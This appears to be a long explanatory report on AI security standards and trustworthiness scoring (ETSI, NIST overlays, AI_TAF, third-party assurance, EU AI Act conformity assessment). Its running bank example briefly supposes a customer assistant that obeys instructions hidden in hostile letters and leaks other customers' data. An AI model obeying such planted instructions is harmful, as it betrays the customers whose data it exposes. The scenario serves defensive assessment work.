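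### The implementation guide and the missing assessment method

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025, TR 104 128) gives organisations more detail. It began as the UK government's companion to its code, and ETSI published it as a technical report in May 2025. At 74 pages, it is more than four times as long as the standard. ETSI wrote it for the April specification, but readers can also use it with the European Standard because the provision numbers stayed the same.

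The guide gives examples of practical ways to meet every provision, set in several imaginary organisations. ETSI lists a company with a customer chatbot, a hospital whose chatbot gives health advice and books appointments, a software company that detects fraud with machine learning, and a law firm that combines an open model with confidential casework. The bank's assistant and its payment-blocking model closely resemble two of these examples.

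The guide's examples show one way of meeting a provision, and an organisation may choose another. ETSI describes the scenarios as non-exhaustive. The guide is a technical report, so it cannot impose requirements, and its list of defined verbs omits "shall". The bank can copy an example and have a good answer for an assessor, but neither can cite the guide as the criterion for passing.

A third document, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess conformity. ETSI's standard refers to it in the present tense, as guidance on evaluating and validating systems against the provisions. In January 2026, however, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British trade association techUK, described it as still in development. In July 2026 it was not among the four documents displayed on the committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*. The page shows only a selection,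 so this does not prove that the specification was still unfinished.

Until an agreed method is in use, assessors will set their own pass marks, as they had to under the 2023 guidelines, so certificates based on their work would be hard to compare. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers repeating an assessment while a system is running.

ETSI also plans a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI. According to ETSI (2026), the report will cover deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, and will be more prescriptive where necessary. Much of that list concerns harm done with AI, which a standard for protecting AI systems largely leaves out.

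### Is anyone using it?

The announcements from the UK government, ETSI and techUK include no uptake figures, so it is unclear how many organisations follow the code or the standard. The consultation results show only how many of the people who chose to reply approved of a proposal. The Estonian and Slovenian adoptions show only that standards bodies published the text, as European rules require. techUK reported in January 2026 that DSIT was looking to raise awareness and broaden adoption, which suggests that the department considered neither sufficient.

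There is no evidence yet on results either. ETSI promises lower compliance costs but gives no amounts. Mueck, who chairs ETSI's board, argues that users of a compliant product can be sure its maker has taken key design principles into account, and don't have to trust a vaguely documented proprietary solution. That is a real advantage if somebody competent has checked the product. If the maker did the checking, users still rely on its word, although they know the 49 requirements it claims to meet. A useful study would compare how often attacks succeed against compliant systems and against similar non-compliant ones.

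The British code has also fallen slightly behind its successor. The government promised to update it to mirror the ETSI standard, but as of May 2026 the web page for the UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) listed no revision since publication. The two texts are so similar that the delay makes little difference to a British company, which can use the European version.

### The American route: functions and controls

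NIST already had a general Cybersecurity Framework when it turned to AI. The framework sorts an organisation's security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These differ from the four functions in NIST's AI risk framework, which cover all aspects of trustworthiness. A profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to a particular subject or industry.

NIST published a preliminary draft of its AI profile, IR 8596, on 16 December 2025, eight days after ETSI adopted its standard. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas. "Secure" means protecting the components of AI systems, which is also the subject of ETSI's standard. "Defend" means using AI to improve an organisation's security, and "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI. A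 bank that used no AI would still need the third area, because criminals can use language models to write convincing emails to its staff.

Comments on the draft Cyber AI Profile closed on 30 January 2026, after a workshop earlier that month. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) list the workshop's themes in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, including the need for consistent AI terms, the stability of the profile over time and requests for more specific guidance with worked use cases. They treat the discussion as material for the next draft, so the profile was still unfinished in August 2026.

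The second American project is closer to a list of requirements. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as limiting access or keeping audit records, which US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five:

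- adapting and using generative systems, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive systems;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- security controls for developers.

The bank's assistant belongs under the first and its payment-blocking model under the second. An agency that already applies the catalogue would not need a separate AI procedure, because its assessors know the controls and how to check them, a considerable advantage over a new standard whose assessment method is unsettled. However, the overlays are not ready. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive systems in January 2026, but its project page listed no full public draft of any of the five as of October 2026.

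### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

NIST called this project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when it changed the abbreviation to COSIS. It made the change because President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order covers official documents and communications.

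The technology and its legal definition stay the same. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), "super intelligence" (SI) means whatever US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, ending in late November, to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one.

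Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. NIST's overlays have the word in their new title, but they would cover even a simple program that predicts late loan payments.

The change also makes documents harder to find. NIST did not alter its earlier publications, so a page headed "Super Intelligence Systems" offers a download about "Securing AI Systems". Some agencies were still using "AI" in December 2026, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Anyone searching for American guidance needs to try both terms, and contracts should cite NIST documents by number as well as title.

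### Organising by stage or by function

Both approaches would lead the bank to take many of the same measures against a hostile letter. The table lists one measure for each function of the Cybersecurity Framework and shows where similar work appears in ETSI's standard. The entries are matched by content.

| Function | Measure for the bank | ETSI phase | Status in ETSI's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
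| Govern | Investigate the supplier before signing | Design | Mandatory |
| Identify | List the assistant, its documents and its connections | Development | Mandatory |
| Protect | Deny the assistant access to letters | Design | Mandatory if its function does not require them |
| Detect | Search the logs for other customers' names | Maintenance | Recommended |
| Respond | Follow a prepared incident plan | Development | Mandatory to have and test the plan |
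| Recover | Restore a known good state | Development | Recommended, though a recovery plan is mandatory |

Sorting principles by stage suits a product that passes from one company to another. If a supplier trains a model and a bank deploys it, a list that names a responsible party for each principle at each stage lets both see what they are responsible for and when. The timing matters because some protections are possible only at a particular stage. For example, the bank cannot remove a poisoned document from the supplier's dataset after training. The stages also include retirement, which a busy organisation easily forgets.

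On the other hand, an arrangement by stages assumes that a system moves through them in order. The bank may be running one version of its assistant, testing a second and designing a third in the same week, all with the same staff and servers. Its incident team needs one plan for all three, so an arrangement by functions suits that team better. The profile also lets the team deal with AI alongside the bank's payment systems and email.

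Neglect after release is also easier to see with functions than with ETSI's phases, because three of the six functions cover detecting an attack, responding to it and restoring service. If nobody at the bank read its logs, the gap would be obvious under "detect", but under ETSI's phases the bank could mark maintenance as done if it had a logging system and a supply of patches. However, a function does not specify who should do the work. A bank that has never seen the training data cannot act on "Protect the training data", though it is sensible advice for the supplier.

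Stages with named roles are better for judging a system that someone else built, because the buyer's main difficulty is finding out what happened before the system arrived. Functions are better suited to running security day to day. ETSI has mapped its requirements to NIST's profile and Singapore's guidelines, so an organisation need not collect its evidence twice. The mapping will need review when NIST finishes the profile. Until then, the bank could use ETSI's provisions in its contract with the supplier, assign the six functions to its own security team, and make log analysis compulsory.

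## Scoring and certifying trustworthiness by stage, 2025 to 2026

ETSI's standard lists what an organisation must do at each stage of an AI system's life, but it sets no pass marks. Several research groups have tried to fill that gap by turning stage-by-stage assessments into a number, a grade or a certificate. The bank with the customer assistant could use such a result to compare two suppliers or decide which weakness to fix first, as long as a better score means a more trustworthy system.

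### AI_TAF: one risk score for each threat

Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, give the arithmetic in full. Their AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework adapts ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard for managing information security risks. An assessor repeats its six phases at every stage of the lifecycle:

1. Initialisation: the assessor records the system's purpose, its current stage, how critical it is, its existing safeguards and its assets. Assets are the parts that a threat could affect, such as datasets, algorithms, models, workflows and people. Each has an owner, the team responsible for it.
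2. Threat assessment: the assessor lists the threats to each asset and rates how often each one occurs.
3. Impact assessment: the assessor rates the damage each threat would do to the properties that matter for this system, such as fairness or accuracy.
4. Vulnerability assessment: the assessor compares the safeguards in place with those available.
5. Risk assessment: the assessor multiplies the three ratings and adjusts the result for the people involved.
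6. Risk management: the organisation chooses further safeguards, including training for its staff.

| Rating | Threat occurs | Safeguards in place | Impact on trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, very high | Twice a year | None | Severe, on all properties |
| 4, high | Once a year | Up to about 40% | Substantial, on most |
| 3, substantial | Every 2 years | About 40–60% | Moderate, on many |
| 2, medium | Every 5 years | About 60–80% | Minimal, on some |
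| 1, low | Every 10 years | More than 80% | Negligible |

Risk is threat × vulnerability × impact, so scores run from 1 to 125. Scores up to 24 are low, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high, and above 75 very high. An assessor can tighten the scales for a critical system, for example by giving a threat the top rating if it occurs twice in ten years.

The vulnerability rating depends on how many safeguards an organisation has, not how strong they are. Denying the bank's assistant access to customers' letters would count for no more than adding a filter that misses half of all hostile instructions. Seralidou and colleagues also assume that the surrounding computers are secure and that the data sources have certificates of integrity. The bank cannot confirm that such certificates exist for a model whose training data it has never seen.

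### The online shop's chatbot, recalculated

The paper's worked example is a chatbot that answers questions and processes orders for a small online shop. The owners care about robustness and fairness. They have four safeguards: data validation, a data policy, API protection, and encryption. They will address very high risks immediately and high risks next year, and will accept the rest.

For four of the seven threats, the paper's final table contradicts its earlier ratings or scale. It scores data poisoning at 80 and evasion at 24, but the earlier ratings give 60 and 40. It labels model extraction's score of 32 "very high", though 32 is medium, and it gives overloading a final level of "substantial", which is not on the paper's four-level risk scale. The table below uses scores recalculated from the earlier ratings. The final levels are one step higher than the scores alone would give because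 the shop's attackers are more skilled than its administrator.

| Threat | Threat × vulnerability × impact | Score and level | Final level | Published final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs, including prompts | 5 × 5 × 5 | 125, very high | Very high | Very high |
| Data poisoning | 5 × 3 × 4 | 60, high | Very high | Very high |
| Evasion | 4 × 5 × 2 | 40, medium | High | Medium |
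| Model extraction | 2 × 4 × 4 | 32, medium | High | Very high |
| Overloading with requests | 2 × 5 × 3 | 30, medium | High | Substantial |
| Bias inherited from data | 1 × 5 × 4 | 20, low | Medium | Medium |
| Model inversion | 1 × 4 × 4 | 16, low | Medium | Medium |

With the corrections, the shop would put off work on model extraction until next year and plan to deal with evasion and overloading, which it would otherwise have accepted.

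A single rating can have the same effect. If the administrator had logged only one of the two poisoning attempts a year, the score would fall from 60 to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48, which is medium. The final level would then be high instead of very high, and the shop would wait a year.

The vulnerability rating for poisoning is no more certain. The paper lists six safeguards if the vague entry "use of tools" counts as one, and the shop has two of them. That is 33 per cent, which gives a rating of 4 and a score of 80. Without the vague entry, the shop has two out of five, or 40 per cent, which is on the border between ratings of 4 and 3. The paper contains both ratings, and a careful assessor could defend either.

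Multiplying the ratings also pushes rare disasters down the list. A severe threat with no safeguards against it scores only 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 if it occurs once in ten years. A trivial threat with no safeguards scores the same if it occurs twice a year (5 × 5 × 1 = 25). Seralidou and colleagues acknowledge that different threats can share a score, and they tell assessors to report the three ratings next to the product. They describe the score as a way of ranking risks, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of harm. This defence is fair if people read the ratings, but the shop's policy uses only the final level.

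### How the people involved change the score

Most risk formulas cover the system and its attackers. Seralidou and colleagues add the maturity of the team that owns each asset, because people have to notice failures, override bad decisions and switch the system off. In workshops, the assessor rates the team on qualities such as responsibility, ethics, resilience, collaboration and technical skill. A weighted average of the ratings gives a maturity level from low to very high.

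A team rated medium or above lowers each risk by one level, and a team rated low raises it by one. But the paper describes a medium team as having "significant gaps" in its maturity, so a team with such gaps still makes the system look safer.

If the organisation also has intelligence about its attackers, the assessor compares their skill with the team's. The original risk falls one level if the team is more skilled, rises one level if the attackers are, and stays the same if they are equal. In the example, the shop's administrator is rated high and its attackers are rated very high, so every risk rose one level except the one already at the top.

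The estimate of the attackers is optional, but leaving it out would reverse the adjustment, and the administrator's high rating would lower every risk by one level. Manipulated inputs would drop from very high to high, so the shop would wait a year before acting on an attack that occurs twice a year and against which it has no safeguards. A skilled administrator might notice such an attack sooner, but her skill does not stop the chatbot from following a malicious message. Skilled teams also tend to install more safeguards, which the vulnerability rating already includes.

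Seralidou and colleagues call the one-level adjustment a heuristic and plan to test the team ratings against evidence. They have not yet tried the framework in live projects, and they accept that a small shop's chatbot is weak evidence of how it would work in hospitals or banks.

### A verdict from outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process that ends in a verdict on the whole system. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish assurance from auditing. In their terms, an audit examines a system's results, usually after release, and looks for violations. Assurance also examines how people built the system, takes place throughout the lifecycle and aims to improve it. They set five requirements for such a process:

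- it covers both the process and its outcomes;
- it includes every lifecycle stage and everyone with a part in the system;
- it gives assessors clear instructions;
- it produces concrete recommendations;
- it has evidence that it is usable and effective.

The assessor first finds the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A chart of responsibilities shows which stages to ask each person about. The assessor interviews them, collects data, code, models and documents, and then gives each of 41 topics two grades, one for process and one for outcome, on a scale from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). If a bank had an excellent plan for monitoring its assistant but nobody had carried it out, the bank might get a 4 for process and a 1 for outcome.

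The grades lead to one of four ratings for each stage and for the system:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but not best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The weakest stage determines the overall rating. A single "lagging" grade limits the whole system to a 2, and missing access limits it to a 1, so a supplier cannot improve its rating by withholding documents. In the Norwegian test of ALTAI, by contrast, assessors without documents had to guess. None of the 41 topics has security as its heading, so an assessor would have to raise prompt injection under risks and harms.

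Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, then presented the framework to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance.

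The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. Leaders at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know its effect on people seeking homes but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that project, and some of the knowledge had left with them. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment may gain most from an early one.

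The experts generally found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. They disagreed about how likely assessors were to make mistakes, and some worried about inconsistent judgements. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Some non-technical interviewees had trouble with the questions, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

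These tests support only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews but not the half of the matrix that grades outcomes. They also used the first system's interviews to design the matrix, so the fact that it describes that system's faults well is weak evidence. No affected community members took part. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and point out that about two-thirds of comparable tools offer no evidence of usefulness.

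### Assigning properties to phases

*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) starts from the properties of a good system and sets out what each one requires at each phase. SMART stands for safety, monitoring, accountability, reliability and transparency. The plus sign stands for privacy and security, data governance, fairness and bias, and guardrails. The six phases run from setting objectives to operation and maintenance, with no separate phase for retirement.

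For safety, the team identifies where the system could cause harm while setting objectives, and writes risk limits and fallback procedures into the requirements. It builds in safeguards during design, then arranges stress tests and independent validation. At deployment it prepares human oversight and a way to return to the previous version, and in operation it monitors drift and runs regular safety audits. Higher-risk systems get stricter controls and testing.

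The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the paper's examples, shows why the later phases matter. Hospitals used this algorithm to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it missed 67 per cent of patients with the condition while raising alerts for 18 per cent of admissions. Under SMART+, a hospital would have set a limit for missed cases in advance and checked the model against it during use. But Kandikatla and Radeljić leave the limit to the organisation, so the framework is more a plan for an assessment than a way of scoring one.

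Assigning properties to phases also leaves open what to do when the properties conflict. Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process*, found no comprehensive method for reconciling them. In their process, a team documents the system, measures its properties, searches for technical improvements and reassesses the system with each one. People then choose among the results. The researchers refined the process with comments from 22 experts and used it to analyse systems at a port, a media organisation and a hospital. The bank could use this approach to see how much accuracy it would lose by making its payment-blocking model fairer, but it would still have to decide whether the loss was acceptable.

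### Which stages do trust marks check?

A trust mark is a label or certificate that shows outsiders a system or organisation has met certain criteria. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) studied the marks in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. On 17 July 2025 the catalogue had 938 tools, of which 24 were trust or quality marks. The researchers counted how often each lifecycle stage, intended user and objective appeared across all entries, using the OECD's own labels.

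The marks most often covered the "verify and validate" and "operate and monitor" stages. Planning and design, and data collection and processing, were covered much less often. Most certification therefore happens when the system already exists. Papademas and colleagues argue that this is often too late, because biased data or an unsafe design may by then be too expensive to fix.

This emphasis is the reverse of that in capAI and ETSI's standard, where about half or more of the items concern design and development. Part of the difference arises because a certifier needs something to inspect, and during validation it can still read the design records. It can refuse a certification mark to a bank that trained a model on badly chosen loan files, but by then the bank has spent the money and will press for a small repair. An early check costs less, but the certifier can only assess plans.

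Transparency was the most common objective of the 938 tools in the catalogue, followed by fairness and robustness. Relatively few tools dealt with digital security. The marks were mainly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom for regulators. Papademas and colleagues see this as a sign that companies are largely regulating themselves.

There are only 24 marks, so a few new schemes could change the pattern. The researchers did not check the OECD's labels. The counts also show which stages a scheme covers but not how strictly it checks them, so a mark with one demanding test of the training data may be worth more than one that checks every stage superficially.

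### The case for independent certification

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI market lacks certification by an independent body. Without it, a company that spends heavily on safety cannot prove this to buyers, and a careless competitor can advertise the same claims. Economists call this a market for lemons, in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount them all, so better quality doesn't earn a higher price. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

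The researchers compared ten existing instruments, including NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and a safety benchmark. They found many strong on governance and measurement, but only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, got a strong rating for giving buyers a clear signal. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

Their proposed certificate would therefore have to produce comparable results, evaluate systems in use as well as models, and measure benefits alongside risks. Assessors would have to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and buyers would have to be able to understand the result. For the bank's assistant, an assessor might measure how many customers got a correct answer sooner than by telephone, and how many hostile letters the assistant obeyed.

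Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections:

- Companies may lack the necessary measurements. The researchers reply that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which an outsider could standardise and verify. A basic level of certificate could rely on these, and higher levels would demand stronger evidence of benefit.
- Law may be the more legitimate instrument. They reply that certification would supplement the law, which sets the minimum but often arrives late. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify AI systems.
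- Buyers may not care. The researchers largely concede this, and say a certificate will matter only if purchasing rules, insurers, investors or regulators take it into account. They cite SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers began to demand it.

The first reply is convincing for large developers but weaker for a bank that buys a model and sees none of its supplier's records. The example of SOC 2 shows that purchasers can make certification common, but it does not show that certified companies suffer fewer break-ins.

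Independence is also hard to arrange, because the company seeking a certificate usually pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A separate organisation paid by the company under review gets a 2, while a 3 requires an auditor appointed and paid by somebody else, with an enforceable right of access. The scale would suit the legal assessment bodies under the AI Act as well as private certifiers.

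A certificate can go out of date as soon as a supplier changes its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "live certification" for certificates that remain valid only while their assumptions hold. Under this scheme, a major update to the bank's model would suspend the certificate or send it for review.

### How an average hides a fatal weakness

An assessor needs a rule for combining many ratings into one result. Suppose the bank scores two assistants out of ten at each of two stages. Assistant A's developer did excellent work, but the assistant obeyed most hostile letters in deployment tests. Assistant B is mediocre at both stages.

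| | Development | Deployment | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Assistant B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging gives a higher score to the assistant that leaks customers' letters, because its good development records offset its failure in deployment. A minimum rule, which takes the lowest mark as the result, gives a higher score to B.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that changing the weights does not solve the problem. If a critical property has weight *w* and a system scores zero on it but full marks on everything else, its weighted average is 1 − *w*. A second system with a uniform, moderate score across all properties will rank lower whenever that score is below 1 − *w*, even though it does better on the critical property. Each weight tends to shrink as an assessor includes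 more properties, so a zero lowers the average less.

*AgentAudit* (2026) scores AI agents, which take actions with little human direction, on ten components. Security has a weight of 0.08, so without a cap, an agent with no security could score 92 out of 100. The method therefore caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical components scores 29.9 or less. However, this means a small difference in security can sharply change the total. An agent with full marks elsewhere gets 94.4 if its security score is 30, but 30 if its security score is 29.9.

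AI_TAF also requires the assessor to average a threat's impact over the chosen properties. Suppose the bank rates the hostile letter 4 for threat and 4 for vulnerability, with an impact of 5 on privacy and 1 on fairness. The average impact is 3, so the score is 48, or medium. Using the privacy impact alone would give 80, or very high.

Averaging scores is reasonable when they measure the same thing. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) accepts averaging results from several datasets that test one property, but objects to averaging across different properties because users differ in what they value. Taking the minimum score is most appropriate when one property depends on another. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) gives the example that an answer has to be true before its fluency matters, and recommends that assessors state their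 rule for combining scores instead of using an average by default.

The minimum rule also has faults. It ranks a system with marks of 10, 10, 10 and 4 below one with four 5s, and it gives credit only for improvements at the weakest point. Ghanem and Al-Bander used a mathematical model to compare five rules for combining grades of audit independence. Averaging overstated audit quality and the minimum rarely did, but the minimum was not always the best predictor.

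The Carnegie Mellon rules also magnify grading mistakes, because one "lagging" grade among 82 is enough to fail a system. If an assessor had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly giving that grade on each item, and the errors were independent, a sound system would have about an 81 per cent chance of failing. A second assessor should therefore check the lowest grades before anyone issues a verdict.

Combining the two rules avoids the worst faults of each. The bank could first reject any assistant that fails a fixed limit, such as one disclosure in a thousand hostile letters, and then rank the rest by their average. The paper containing the proof recommends this order, and it fits the certification proposal, which combines a minimum level of safety with partial credit for further achievements. Another option is to publish both results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026)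 calculates a mean and a worst-case score from the same tests, but it then averages the worst-case scores over many test items, which can again hide a failure.

### Would two assessors give the same score?

None of these rules can produce a reliable score from unreliable ratings. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60 per cent of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised larger differences.

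This is respectable agreement, but multiplying the ratings can turn small differences between assessors into large ones. Under AI_TAF, an assessor who rates a threat 5, 3 and 4 gets a score of 60, which is high risk. A colleague who rates each one point lower gets 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, which is low risk.

The two assessors disagreed most where documents described a safeguard but no separate file or setting proved it was in force. They settled those cases by giving the lower rating. Better evidence would probably reduce these disagreements.

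Evidence helps less when experts hold different values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three experts who rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Because the experts followed different clinical approaches, they disagreed consistently, and most of all on the highest-stakes items. An average of their ratings might describe a position none of them held.

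The same person can also rate the same software flaw differently at different times. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examined CVSS, a widely used scale for the severity of such flaws. When 59 people repeated their ratings after nine months, 68 per cent of them changed a severity level.

High agreement among assessors would not prove they were right, since they may all make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A certifier that replaced its human assessors with several similar models might get very consistent scores and miss the same attack every time.

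### Do higher scores mean fewer failures?

None of these works reports whether systems with high scores fail less often in use. In the wider literature, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that more than 66 per cent were concepts or proposals and that most lacked an independent external auditor.

A simple comparison of scores and failures could mislead. Rich organisations may score well and have fewer failures for other reasons, such as better staff. A bank that monitors its assistant closely will score well but discover more failures than a bank that never checks its logs. Kim and colleagues say a proper test would be a randomised study over several years, in which some teams used the framework and others carried on as before. Researchers would also need reliable records of failures, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues note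 that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting them.

The research teams defend publishing their frameworks before such evidence exists. Kim and colleagues rely on the widely held premise that a system's design and governance affect its behavior, and they do not claim to have proved it. Through interviews, they did find real faults, such as a tool that its intended users had not asked for. Seralidou and colleagues offer their scores for setting priorities and want comparisons with other frameworks.

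These are good reasons for an organisation to use the methods internally. If an assessment leads the bank to find a missing safeguard, the bank benefits even if the score is wrong. The reasons are weaker for putting a score on a certificate, because a customer can rely only on the result.

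## Legal conformity assessment and monitoring after release, 2024 to 2026

Scores and private certificates are voluntary. Under the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, makers of high-risk systems will have to show that their systems meet legal requirements before selling or using them, and keep checking them afterwards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

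### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A listed system can be exempt if it plays only a minor part, such as performing a narrow procedural task, and does not materially influence decisions. Its maker must then document why it is exempt and register the system. Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system under one of these laws is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

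Annex III lists scoring people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting fraud. It therefore doesn't cover the bank's customer assistant or its payment-blocking model, but a model the bank builds to score loan applicants is high-risk.

Most duties fall on the provider, a term with much the same meaning as in the 2023 agency guidelines. The bank is the provider of its loan model, even if no other company uses it, because the bank puts the model into service under its own name.

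### The provider's duties over the lifecycle

| When | Duty | What the bank would do for its loan model |
|---|---|---|
| From design onwards | Risk management (Article 9) | List risks such as wrongful refusals, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the model's life |
| Development and use | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test the accuracy of its predictions and protect the model against poisoned data and evasion |
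| Throughout | Quality management (Article 17) | Write down who approves data, tests and changes, and follow those procedures |
| Before first use | Conformity assessment and declaration (Articles 43 and 47) | Check the model against the Act and sign a declaration that it conforms |
| After a substantial change | New conformity assessment (Article 43) | Repeat the check |
| After release | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Collect data on the model's performance and tell the authorities about serious failures |

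ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes how these duties connect. The provider records its risk and monitoring plans, and their results, in the system's technical documentation, and includes the procedures for carrying them out in its quality management. The assessor uses both as evidence, and a copy of the final declaration is added to the documentation. A bank that leaves monitoring until after launch would therefore have incomplete documentation at the time of the assessment.

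A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For a model that keeps learning, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes within that description need no new assessment. The bank could document that it will retrain its loan model every month and specify how much the model's behaviour may shift. Drift happens without anyone changing the system, so the loan model could become much less accurate during a recession without triggering a reassessment. The bank would detect the problem only through monitoring.

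The Omnibus also changed the rules for companies that build on another company's AI. A provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider will get. If a buyer turns a finished product into a high-risk system, the original provider must hand over documentation, describe known failures and allow testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that customers may not make such a change. If the bank bought a ready-made assistant whose terms ruled out high-risk uses and began using it to score applicants, it could take on all the legal duties without getting any of the supplier's documents.

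### When the provider may assess itself

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, including credit scoring | The provider |
| Products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |
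| Vehicles, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery | Whoever the sector's own law names, once regulators have added AI requirements to that law |

A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved for the task. Common specifications are requirements that the European Commission can issue itself where standards are missing. A biometrics provider that has applied all the relevant standards may still choose a notified body.

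No outsider has to examine the bank's loan model before it starts scoring applicants. The same is true of software that ranks job candidates or marks exams. The bank assesses itself, much as in the voluntary self-assessments of 2019 to 2023, and has the same temptation to judge itself kindly. But authorities can now demand the file afterwards and fine the bank for breaking the rules.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body, called a notified body, if it applies harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer may use this option for a high-risk product only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Because the AI standards are late, more products need assessment by notified bodies, but the arrangements for approving those bodies are also late.

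### The new dates and the reasons for them

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union says the delay was needed mainly because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. It argues that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs too much. This is a good argument for postponing assessments by notified bodies, because a biometrics company cannot pass one until a body is approved to carry it out. The argument is weaker for risk management and monitoring. The bank can count its wrongful refusals without a notified body, and loan applicants will wait 16 months longer for that protection.

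The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of the same type and model share the exemption. If the bank launched its loan model in November 2027, it could keep using the same design without ever assessing it under the Act, and would have a reason to put off a redesign that the model needed. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

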